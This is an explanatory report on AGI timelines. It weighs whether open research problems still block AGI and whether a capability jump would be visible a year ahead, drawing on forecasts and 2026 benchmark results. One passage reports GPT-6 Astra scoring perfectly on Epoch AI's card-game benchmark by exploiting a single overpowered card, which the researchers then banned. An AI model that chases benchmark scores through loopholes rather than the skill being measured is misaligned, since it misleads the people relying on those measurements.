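# Are fundamental problems still blocking artificial general intelligence, and would we see it coming a year ahead?

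## What is being claimed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work a capable human can. No agreed test for it exists, and forecasts of its arrival run from next year to the next century. Some people who expect a long wait think AGI cannot come until researchers solve certain basic problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. They also think a solution would take time to develop into a working system, so the world would see a major rise in capability coming, perhaps a year ahead.

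This report examines two separate claims. The obstacle claim is that AGI requires solving research problems that are still open. Each of these problems is a foundational obstacle, meaning a missing ability that requires a new research idea, not just more computing power, data or engineering. The notice claim is that outsiders could see a capability jump (a large, rapid increase in what AI systems can do) about a year before it arrived. This claim applies to jumps that stop well short of AGI, so it matters even if AGI is decades away.

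People disagree about how big an idea must be to count as new. The online publication AI Frontiers sorts advances into incremental research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, and paradigm shifts on the scale of the pretrained transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A gap that incremental work can close is not a foundational obstacle. Much of the argument between sceptics and optimists is about which kind of advance a given gap requires.

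### What counts as AGI

The definition of AGI can by itself decide whether fundamental problems still block it. In September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with its model Astra. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser asked researchers what the term now means and got incompatible answers. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. If he is right, no fundamental problems still block AGI. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before companies took up the term, says a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, and would learn and reason much better than people do from far less data.

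Forecasts also depend on the definition. Yarrow Bouchard, a sceptic who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about how to do the most good), pointed out in October 2025 that AI researchers gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2047 or by 2116, depending on the wording.

Bouchard's own definition of AGI is a system that thinks, plans, learns and solves problems as a human does, at a human level of competence. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (Newman, 2025) defines it as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet. A system that did all the same work without learning as a human does would meet Newman's definition but might fail Bouchard's. The definition at the head of this section is closer to Newman's, since it concerns the work and not how the system does it.

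### How developers make a current model

Most leading systems have at their core a large language model, a neural network with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights, that determine its output. Developers first pretrain the network, adjusting its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. They then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known solution or a program that must pass tests, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct attempts. The developer then fixes the weights and releases the model. The model can still use notes and instructions in its input during a session, but ordinary use does not change the weights.

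People compare models on benchmarks, which are set collections of tasks with a scoring rule, usually one a computer can apply.

By late 2026 this recipe, with many refinements, had achieved a lot. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within ten days that November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, along with proofs separating major classes of algebraic complexity. Human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

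### Six open problems

In November 2025, Bouchard gave a full statement of the claim that fundamental problems still block AGI. The post, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists six such problems.

Hierarchical planning is the ability to handle tasks nested inside other tasks. Making a sandwich, for example, includes getting the bread, which includes walking to the kitchen. Continual learning means lastingly improving from experience after deployment without losing earlier skills, which a model with fixed weights can't do. Text is already divided into units, so a model can assign a probability to each possible next word. Video is harder to learn from because a single pixel means nothing and there are too many possible next frames to list. To predict what a car will do at a red light, a system probably needs some grasp of cars, roads and traffic lights.

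Data efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to acquire a skill. Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated 971,000 human games, about 18.5 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game, and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Generalisation is the ability to handle things the training data barely covered. For example, a classifier that has seen 1,000 photographs of bananas may not recognise a cartoon one. The last problem is reliability. Many jobs need a system that succeeds 99.999% of the time, not 90%, and Bouchard argues that each step up demands exponentially more data. She cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who in 2023 named reliability as the most likely reason language models might disappoint economically, though he did not expect them to.

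Bouchard claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six problems. Her obstacle claim requires only that the problems remain unsolved and that AGI depends on solving them. Whether there has been progress matters only to how long AGI will take. The claim of no progress is also the least well supported part of the post. Her worked examples for data efficiency and generalisation are image classifiers and game-playing systems, which are poor evidence about what language models can or cannot do.

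Bouchard refuses to forecast from trends. Like the physicist David Deutsch, she holds that extending a trend without a theory of its cause amounts to believing in magic. She adds that the trend is ambiguous. Someone impressed by AI in general will project rapid progress, while someone who sees little movement on the six problems could just as well project that AGI will take centuries. She concludes that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years and that, after that, nobody can say whether it is 30 years off or 120.

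Bouchard advises readers to ignore question-and-answer benchmarks and follow the research on each problem, judging it qualitatively for now, because a bad measure of something poorly understood misleads more than it informs. She has a point, since benchmark scores have often meant less than they seemed to. But she grants that impressions of progress will vary from person to person, and her method gives readers no way to tell whether a jump is one year away or ten.

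Bouchard says it is impossible for AGI to invent itself, because humans would first have to invent a system that can invent things. She thinks people who see current AI as close to this misunderstand the technology. This passage has dated, since AI systems were producing new mathematics a year later. Bouchard was still a sceptic in October 2026, when she published a post titled *The sloppy research fuelling fears of superhuman AI*.

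### "Not credible" as a probability

Calling near-term AGI "not credible" could mean that it has less than an even chance or that it has almost none, and the two meanings call for very different behaviour. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, said in a 2026 interview with Wiblin that AGI could easily be more than a decade away and that AI improving itself will probably not set off an intelligence explosion. He still finds such an explosion credible, and wants preparations that would work whether AGI came next year or after 2040. It seems best to follow him and call a prospect credible when it is likely enough to plan for.

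Scott Alexander thinks someone could accept the obstacle claim and still find it credible that AGI will arrive soon. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, he applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *t* years should last about *t* more. In its usual form, the chance of waiting at least another *s* years is *t*/(*t* + *s*). The transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for an advance of that size is nine years, and the chance of one within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old, which gives a 25% chance of something equally large within a little over five years.

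The rule uses no information about the problem itself, and it gives the odds of some big breakthrough, not of the one AGI needs. Its estimate also depends heavily on how many breakthroughs are needed. If Bouchard's six problems required six different ideas, each with an independent 25% chance of turning up in the period, the chance of getting them all would be about one in 4,000. If the six are symptoms of a single missing idea, the chance stays at 25%. So a sceptic who wants to say "not credible", and not just "less likely than not", has to show that the obstacles are several and separate, or else unusually hard.

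### From obstacles to notice

The claim that fundamental problems still block AGI can be used to support the claim that we would see it coming a year ahead. If AGI needs a new idea, the argument goes, outsiders will have something to observe at every stage of its development. Someone will first try the idea on a small system, where it will work badly. They will then publish it or put it in a product, other groups will test it, and a company will spend months or years making it work at full size.

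Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, came closest to making this argument in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He thinks continual learning is the biggest missing piece. Because companies have an incentive to release innovations quickly, he expects the public to see "a broken early version" before one that works, and so to get "lots of heads up". He also notes that two years separated GPT-4 from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, although the idea behind o1 looks simple in hindsight. Alexander's chronology has a longer gap of five years, from the transformer to ChatGPT.

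Neither gap quite measures advance notice. An outsider would have had five years' notice of ChatGPT only by knowing in 2017 which of that year's papers mattered. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also objects directly to the last step of the reasoning. Most of those five years went into scaling up, he argues, and the big laboratories have now done that, so a company willing to bet on a new method could give it enormous computing power almost at once. If the present approach stalled, he would expect "a few months of confusion" while laboratories tried the alternatives they already had.

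Nobody prominent seems to have defended a figure of exactly one year. Bouchard's post includes no promise of any notice. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni promised ample time, and Patel's phrase is no more exact. Such phrases are hard to test because almost any interval can pass for ample afterwards. Setting the threshold at one year lets us check whether past jumps came with that much notice.

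### Four positions

The two claims can come apart, and each of the four combinations has people at or near it.

Patel comes close to accepting both claims. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a human does, and in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he still held that current systems lack the core learning ability that AGI needs. Yet he expects a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models once continual learning works, and his argument doesn't establish how long a broken version of it will exist before a working one. Newman is more definite. He thought AGI needed several more breakthroughs, could hardly imagine it before the end of 2028, and listed signs the public could see if it were only a few years off, such as the widespread use of AI agents on open-ended tasks lasting hours. Most of those signs would have to appear by 2026, giving about two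 years' notice. But he thought the most important sign, how much AI is speeding up AI research, might be invisible outside the companies.

One can also accept the obstacles and still expect no advance notice. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom and doom 1*, is as firm as any sceptic that language models will never scale to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people in essentially every domain. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, probably in 5 to 25 years. But he thinks that algorithm will look like an obscure research toy until very late. Once it is clearly relevant to AGI, he guesses that reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of further research. He allows at most two years between the algorithm seeming irrelevant and superintelligence, and possibly no time at all, because a single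 training run might make it clearly relevant and bring it to superintelligence in the same week. These guesses have no experiment behind them and rest on his belief that human intelligence has a fairly simple core, which, once found, would deliver everything else quickly. They do show that inferring advance notice from the obstacles requires another premise, that a new method would be visibly mediocre for a long time.

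*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, includes a historical parallel. Leo Szilard foresaw nuclear weapons and could warn the American government about them in 1939, but he could not have said that the first would be ready to test in six years.

Someone can also believe that no fundamental obstacles remain and expect advance warning. If more computing power and steady engineering are enough, and capability rises along smooth curves, a forecaster can extend the curves to estimate when a given ability will arrive. Alexander leans towards this view. He takes no firm position on whether language models will be enough, but he thinks their scaling trend is the best guide to the future even if they aren't, because a new paradigm would probably continue from where they stopped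 at the same rate. Bouchard rejects this method. Two people may therefore agree that a jump would be visible a year ahead but disagree about whether to look for it in research papers or benchmark curves.

The remaining position is that any new ideas needed will come soon and with little warning, so even a real obstacle may delay progress by only months. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts' view that superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year, with AI speeding up research in what could become a runaway loop. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, made the case to Patel in a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He did not deny that continual learning was unsolved, but he expected AI to match the best programmers around early 2028 and then accelerate research so much that an advance Patel would put in 2032 would come later in 2028.

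Visibility may not be enough if people cannot agree on what they are seeing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has long argued that there will be no alarm everyone agrees on. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, reached a similar view from inside government. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) wrote that the most basic disputes about AI's future are still open, and that he does not expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course.

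## Can AI systems keep learning after training, and from few examples?

Bouchard lists both continual learning and data efficiency as unsolved problems, and Patel thinks continual learning is the biggest gap between current models and AGI. In practice, a job requires both, since a new employee has to learn it from a few weeks of experience and then retain what they learned. Current systems do part of this by keeping notes, and much of the disagreement is about how much more notes can achieve.

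### Why released models don't learn

A released model's weights are fixed, so praising it in a conversation does not train it. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the AI news publication Transformer, compares such a model to the man in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself.

Continuing to train the model on whatever it encounters, the obvious fix, causes catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys skills the model already had. We can see why in a model with only two weights, *w* and *b*, and two tasks that share *w*. On task A, the model outputs *w*, and the right answer is 2. On task B, it outputs *w* + *b*, and the right answer is 6.

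Training on task A sets *w* to 2 and leaves *b* at 0. The developer then trains on task B alone. At first, the output on task B is 2, which is 4 too low. Raising either weight reduces the error equally, so the standard training method raises both by the same amount until *w* is 4 and *b* is 2. The output on task B is now correct, but the output on task A has risen from the correct value of 2 to 4. Setting *w* to 2 and *b* to 4 would have given the right answer on both tasks, but training did not favor that solution because task A was no longer in the data. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* describes this as "no pressure to preserve old-task loss", where loss means error.

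The standard remedies are to mix some of task A back into the training data, hold *w* fixed and train only *b*, or add a penalty for moving *w* away from 2. Researchers had tried versions of all three in deep networks by 2017. But if there were no *b*, *w* = 2 would be right for task A, *w* = 6 would be right for task B, and a compromise of 4 would be wrong for both. This is the stability–plasticity dilemma: a system can't learn if it protects everything it knows, but it forgets if it changes freely. Large networks have more room for both tasks because they have billions of weights, but the developer still has to find weights that suit both without retraining on everything.

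Researchers described this forgetting in 1989, and it persists in bigger networks. Transformer's article mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. There is also little theory to guide a fix. The field lacked an account of when and why continual learning fails, so Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026) developed a theory for deep, wide networks in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*.

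Developers have other reasons to keep the weights fixed. If conversations changed them, malicious users could teach a model to be racist. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has pointed out that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid for a model that kept changing. So the frozen weights in today's products are partly a choice, and they don't prove that developers can't build models that keep learning.

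### Learning from context and notes

A system with fixed weights can still improve if something outside the weights changes. The simplest method is to leave its past work in the context window, the text a model can take in at once. OpenAI showed with GPT-3 in 2020 that a model can pick up a task from examples in its input. Several companies now offer windows of one to two million tokens (words or word fragments), and two million tokens is about 25 novels. But the model loses what it learned this way once the text drops out of the window. The other method is external memory, in which the system writes notes to files and software later puts the relevant ones back into the window.

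*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these methods achieve. In one of its six tasks, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so learning the database's quirks early would improve its later scores. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes outdated.

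A strong model might score well on such a task without learning anything. The researchers therefore ran each system twice, once with its experience of earlier questions and once starting afresh on every question. They defined the gain from learning as

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, achieved 25.4% of its possible improvement. For comparison, a system that went from 40 to 55 out of 100 would have gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. ACE, a memory system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained only 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost more to run than any other system tested.

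Asawa and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves them when needed, gained 20.2%, while plain context gained 20.1% at almost the same cost. The evidence is firmer that even the best system missed most of the possible improvement and barely learned in three of the six tasks, including poker.

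Besides forgetting, another cause was that agents often settled on an explanation after a few observations and kept to it after feedback had shown it was wrong. A perfect memory would not fix this and might make it worse. A good continual learner also has to identify what to discard. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) argues that prioritizing retention can get in the way of adapting when the environment changes.

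Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported a starker result. Models played the opening segment of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card game about exploring a wilderness, up to 30 times in a row. They could take notes, and they knew that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement and stayed far below an expert human's 20 objectives out of 21. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 cards per round to the game's main hazard, compared with 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play. The models also seldom tried different kinds of deck. They were bad at using good notes as well as at writing them, since an expert's advice helped them achieve only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a more explicit guide later helped more.

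### Changing the weights

The established way to add new knowledge to a model's weights is to retrain it periodically. The developer collects new data, mixes in old material to limit forgetting, and releases an updated model. Records of how people use a model are an attractive source of training data because they contain the situations the model gets wrong. The coding company Cursor has used them to update its Composer model as often as every five hours. That comes close to continual learning, although engineers still decide what the training rewards. Other developers limit their use of these records. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it would keep business customers' traffic for 30 days for safety purposes and would not train new models on it.

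Low-rank adaptation takes less compute than updating all the weights. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, which is like holding *w* fixed and training only *b*. It works for small adjustments but can't handle large changes in skill. Sparse memory fine-tuning similarly gives the network a bank of memory slots and updates only those that the new information activates most strongly.

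Other methods change weights while the model is in use. In test-time training, the system adjusts some weights before it answers by training on its own input, for example by predicting the next word of a document it is reading. This is continual learning only if the system keeps the adjustments afterwards. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, puts a small memory network beside a frozen main model, and the small network updates its own weights when it receives surprising input. Self-distillation uses one model as both teacher and pupil. The teacher copy has worked examples or feedback in its context, and training moves the pupil copy, which lacks that context, towards the teacher's answers. The aim is to move what the model learned from context into its weights.

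Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, attracted the most attention. It divides a network into layers that update at different speeds, so that fast layers can absorb new information at once while slow ones protect older knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. Its versions had 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, roughly a thousandth of the trillion that outsiders estimate for Gemini 3 Pro. The tests showed that HOPE forgot less, but not that it could acquire new skills in a realistic setting. When asked whether the method was enough for continual learning, its lead author, Ali Behrouz, said "I doubt that." Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that it was not a breakthrough. He said a true continual learner would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem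 it was solving, both of which people still do for these systems.

HOPE is roughly what Patel's "broken early version" would look like in the research literature. It was public and specialists noticed it immediately, but they could not agree on whether it mattered, so it did little to help outsiders judge how close a solution was.

### The case for learning from experience

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the field has gone wrong at a more basic level. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they based their case on what they call the big world hypothesis. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that everything an agent knows is an approximation,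 which it must keep correcting. They therefore think no training set is ever big enough, and they call synthetic data (computer-generated training material) "a big mistake". Sutton thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He also finds the phrase "continual learning" odd, because all learning in people and animals is continual.

The hypothesis is most convincing for knowledge that nobody could have written down in advance, such as how a particular factory's machines tend to fail. It doesn't settle where an agent should store that knowledge. An agent could track a changing world in its notes, so Sutton and Javed also need the premise that some skills can't be captured in notes. That is plausible, since a person doesn't become a fluent pianist by rereading a practice diary, but it is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between piano playing and accountancy.

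Sutton also says that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm from his group that repeatedly resets a small share of a network's least useful units to random values. It was designed for a different problem, in which networks that train for a long time on changing tasks gradually become unable to learn anything new. Keeping a network able to learn doesn't by itself protect what it has already learned, so his claim of a cure is still a prediction. Oak Lab's target, a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, is far beyond anything in the interview.

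Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a prominent researcher there, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. According to the publication Transformer, this left some outsiders wondering whether Anthropic knew something they didn't.

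Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI gave a reason for optimism about continual learning that doesn't depend on a secret method. He expected that scaling up existing systems would produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". If he is right, continual learning is not a fundamental obstacle.

### Did 2026 bring a solution?

Models got better at learning from their own notes during 2026. Epoch AI's board game benchmark gives the clearest evidence, because the same group tested successive models on it. To isolate learning, the researchers compared a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it had only two playthroughs and had to do its best immediately. In July the difference was zero or negative. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, reports that by October Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives out of 21 in one setting, and other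 leading models gained two or three.

Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. The best human player had found the same trick. The researchers banned the card anyway because they wanted to measure broader learning rather than the discovery of one loophole.

Anthropic reported a similar trend in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In the card game Slay the Spire, being able to keep notes in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. This is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's scores, because the ratio can be large even when both gains are small.

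Learning through notes still had clear limits. Epoch AI stopped running 18-playthrough tests because the extra practice made little difference. However, an outside audit had criticised the set-up for not bringing out the models' full ability, and Epoch AI accepted that a different design might produce more learning.

The broadest test of the year was the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), published in October. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks from their own work. Each task is a series of five assignments that build on one another. In one, an engineer's team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent works out which later bug fixes affect the team's chips, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks the security of the result, and writes a notice for customers. The weights stay fixed throughout the exam, but the system keeps the notes and procedures it saves.

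The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with a second attempt after feedback. Two scoring rules make these results look worse than they are. First, an agent that fails an assignment can't go on to the next, and the later ones count as failures. A system with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 46% of all assignments and complete about 24% of the tasks. Second, an assignment counts as passed only if the work meets every item on a checklist, and the checklists average 27 items. The results still show that agents can't yet reliably complete long professional projects. They are less informative about learning, because the pass rate doesn't separate what a system learned along the way from how good it was at the start.

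None of the tested systems changed its weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues likewise say that memory features are already widely used, but that changing a model's weights after deployment is still being researched.

Douglas did not say what would count as satisfying. If he meant that widely used models would improve at a job and retain the improvement, as an employee does, that had not happened by the end of 2026. If useful learning from notes is enough, that had begun to happen. The post *When Memories Get Good* made a more modest forecast, that better notes and longer contexts would make continual learning "quite useful over 2026 and 2027", and it has held up better.

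Progress in learning from notes also matters for whether we would see AGI coming a year ahead. Another post, *Continual Learning*, starts from a definition of AGI on which current models score zero for long-term memory storage, and argues that nobody can forecast an ability that shows no incremental progress. There is now some progress to follow, but only over a few months and in one game. It also came quickly, since Epoch AI reported no measurable learning in July and a gain of five objectives about three months later.

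### Learning from few examples

Language models learn from far more language than people do. A child has heard or read something like 100 million words by age thirteen. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much.

One objection to this comparison is that children don't start from nothing. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so perhaps we should compare pretraining with evolution and childhood combined. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify each of the brain's trillions of connections. Evolution could still have given us some instincts and a very good way of learning. Sceptics say the models lack such a way of learning, so the objection partly supports their view.

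People who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason without trouble, which suggests that the quantity of sensory data isn't what makes human learning efficient. This weakens another objection, that children also see, touch and act, and so take in much more data than any library contains.

For forecasting, it is more useful to treat pretraining as a substitute for childhood and compare how quickly a pretrained model and an adult learn something new, because the developer pays for pretraining once and can copy the result. This comparison would not satisfy Bach, who expects a truly intelligent system to manage without reading the entire internet. It matters more under Newman's definition, which concerns the work a system can do.

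The gap is much smaller on this comparison. In July and August 2026, Epoch AI recruited 15 people to play Earthborne Rangers, two of whom dropped out early. They had the same information as the models and the same limit of ten playthroughs. After GPT-6 Astra came out, leading models scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the best person. These are final scores, though, and a model may have scored well because it started from a higher level. According to R&D World, Astra also needed fewer moves than the typical person on nearly all the levels it completed in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games.

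ByteDance's Seed research team studied the speed of learning on a larger scale in *EdgeBench* (2026). It gave five models at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, in areas from software engineering to formal mathematics. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. The agents could test their work and submit it for feedback. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far closely followed the curve

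score = *S* / (1 + (*h*/*t*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time spent, *S* is the highest score the model would ever reach, *h* is the time it takes to get halfway there, and *β* controls how steep the rise is. With *S* = 60, *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 1, for example, the score would be 30 after two hours, 45 after six and about 51 after twelve. Among models released since September 2025, learning speed doubled roughly every three months.

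Some of this is real learning, since agents that worked continuously did better than agents that spent the same time on repeated fresh starts. But the measure can overstate learning, because a best score so far can never fall, and a model that works faster will seem to learn faster even if it needs just as many attempts. The study also measured improvement only within a single task, so we can't tell from it whether an agent would do better on the next one.

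The curve is smooth only on average. On individual tasks, some agents improved steadily, while others made no progress for hours and then improved suddenly. The researchers could use the first six and a half hours of data to predict a model's average score at hour twelve to within about a point. The curves for single tasks were too irregular to predict that precisely.

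## Do planning, reliability and understanding of the physical world remain unsolved?

Bouchard's list also includes learning from video, hierarchical planning, reliability and generalisation. If current methods lack some essential idea, performance on these problems should stay poor however much computing power, data and engineering developers add, whereas it should rise if the methods just aren't good enough yet. Tracking performance over time is an imperfect test, because a score can stay near zero for months and then rise sharply, but it is better than judging from one impressive or embarrassing example.

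### Why video is hard to predict

A world model is an internal representation that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. A driver uses one when she brakes because a ball has rolled into the road and a child may follow it.

The simplest way to learn such a model from video is to train a network to output the next frame and penalise it for every pixel it gets wrong. Suppose a car at a junction turns left half the time and right half the time. A pixel on the left of the frame will be bright (1) if the car goes left and dark (0) if it goes right. If the network outputs a brightness of *x*, its average squared error is

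½(1 − *x*)² + ½*x*²,

which is lowest at *x* = ½. So the network learns to draw a half-bright ghost of a car on both sides of the junction, which is a frame that will never occur. Language models avoid this because they give each possible next word its own probability. Modern video generators avoid it too, by producing one possible future instead of an average of them all, so blurring no longer shows that pixel prediction must fail. But they still have to get the leaves on the trees right, and the leaves have no bearing on what the car will do.

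Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in 2025, has long argued that models should ignore unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves. He proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which uses an encoder, a network that turns a piece of video into a list of numbers summarising it. During training, researchers hide part of a video. The encoder summarises the visible part, and a second network uses that summary to predict the summary of the hidden part. Training reduces the distance between this prediction and the summary that an encoder produces from the hidden part itself. Because the system predicts summaries rather than pixels, it can leave out details it can't predict.

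This creates a new way to fail, because an encoder that gave every video the same summary would make prediction perfect but useless. Researchers call this collapse and guard against it by, for example, penalizing summaries that vary too little. *VJEPA* (2026) points out another problem, which is that V-JEPA, the video version, makes a single prediction and has no explicit measure of the uncertainty in that prediction. At the junction, it can predict a point between the summaries for "left" and "right", which brings back the averaging problem. Or the encoder can leave out the car's direction altogether, even though other drivers need to know it.

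### What video-trained systems can do

Meta's V-JEPA 2 has gone furthest in testing LeCun's idea on real robots. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, it trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then identified 77.3% of the actions in a standard test of motion understanding. Anticipating actions was harder, and on a set of kitchen videos it scored 39.7% on a measure that gives credit if the right next action is among the system's top five guesses.

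The researchers next trained a version on less than 62 hours of unlabelled video of robot arms, so that it could predict the results of an arm's movements. A robot can plan with such a model by trying out movements in it and choosing the one whose predicted result comes closest to a goal. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that this worked for grasping and moving objects in places the system had not seen, without training on the particular task. But the robot only worked out how to reach each intermediate goal, and the researchers supplied those goals.

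Google's Genie 3 does predict pixels, turning a written description into a photorealistic scene that an AI agent can move around in. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that the scenes last only a few minutes and allow little beyond walking and jumping. World Labs, which builds a similar generator, wrote that both systems show "what a viewer would see, not what is". A generated city may look flawless from above but show serious flaws when someone drives through it.

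People in the field disagree about what would fix this. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, calls today's systems "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to OpenAI's 2019 language model. If he is right, they mainly need scale, and above all data. The ideal data is first-person video of ordinary chores, which is so scarce that companies pay people to cook and do laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. LeCun thinks the design matters more. Transformer reports that before he left Meta, he said making language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars to build models that simulate cause and effect in general, including outside the physical world.

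### Do language models already have world models?

LeCun's case would be weaker if systems trained only to predict the next word formed world models. Transformer describes two studies that offer conflicting evidence on this. In 2022, researchers trained an early variant of GPT on lists of moves from Othello, a game played with discs on a grid, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. The network's internal activity still came to represent the board, and the network used that representation to play.

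In the later study, researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City until the predictions were almost flawless. But the street map implied by the transformers' internal workings was full of nonsensical routes and physically impossible connections.

The two results are compatible. A network learns as much of a world model as it needs to predict its training data. Othello has a small board and strict rules, so tracking the board is the best way to predict moves. In a city, a network can give correct directions by learning local patterns that don't form a coherent map, though these directions may fail when a street closes. The New York result therefore shows that near-perfect predictions don't guarantee a coherent world model, but it doesn't rule out that next-word prediction can produce one.

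Language models can now also write a world model as a program. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented Schema, software that has a model work out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle game without changing the model's weights. The model writes the rules as a program, compares the program's predictions with what has happened so far, corrects the rules, and plans its moves by running the program. This works well for a grid of coloured squares with exact rules, but nobody knows how to write a short program that predicts how a wet shirt folds.

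AI may still lack a principle it needs to understand the physical world. Systems trained on video have improved with more data, which suggests the gap is shrinking, but they started from a low level, and grasping objects to reach goals that people have chosen is much easier than running a kitchen. How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. A system that can't load a dishwasher could still do nearly all the cognitive work that a person can, but it would not meet Newman's definition, which covers more than 95% of economic activity.

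### Planning with nested goals

Dividing a task into smaller goals makes planning far easier. If a task takes 20 steps with ten options at each, a planner that considers every possible sequence has to consider 10²⁰. If it first divides the task into four stages of five steps, each with its own goal, it has to consider only 4 × 10⁵, or 400,000. The reduction depends on choosing good intermediate goals, which people did for V-JEPA 2's robot.

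Office work has the same structure. An instruction such as "launch in a new market" involves smaller jobs, which involve still smaller ones. Transformer reports that leading language models are getting better at breaking work down this way but are often unreliable on long tasks. Supporters of world models suspect that language models need a better grasp of cause and effect.

Language models do have one advantage in planning, because human writing is full of plans at every level of detail. A model can write a list of subgoals and work through it, and this has worked better than one would expect from Bouchard's claim of no progress. In the video game Slay the Spire, a player builds a deck of cards over a long series of fights, so an early choice can decide the game much later. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling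 to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

Models are also getting better at multi-step work on a computer, such as filling in forms and updating customer records. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such work, taking about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7%, taking about 75 minutes per task.

These results show that the models are getting better at longer tasks, but not whether they plan the way Bouchard describes, with goals nested several levels deep. Where someone has stated the final goal clearly, the shortfall in planning seems to be shrinking.

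### How errors add up

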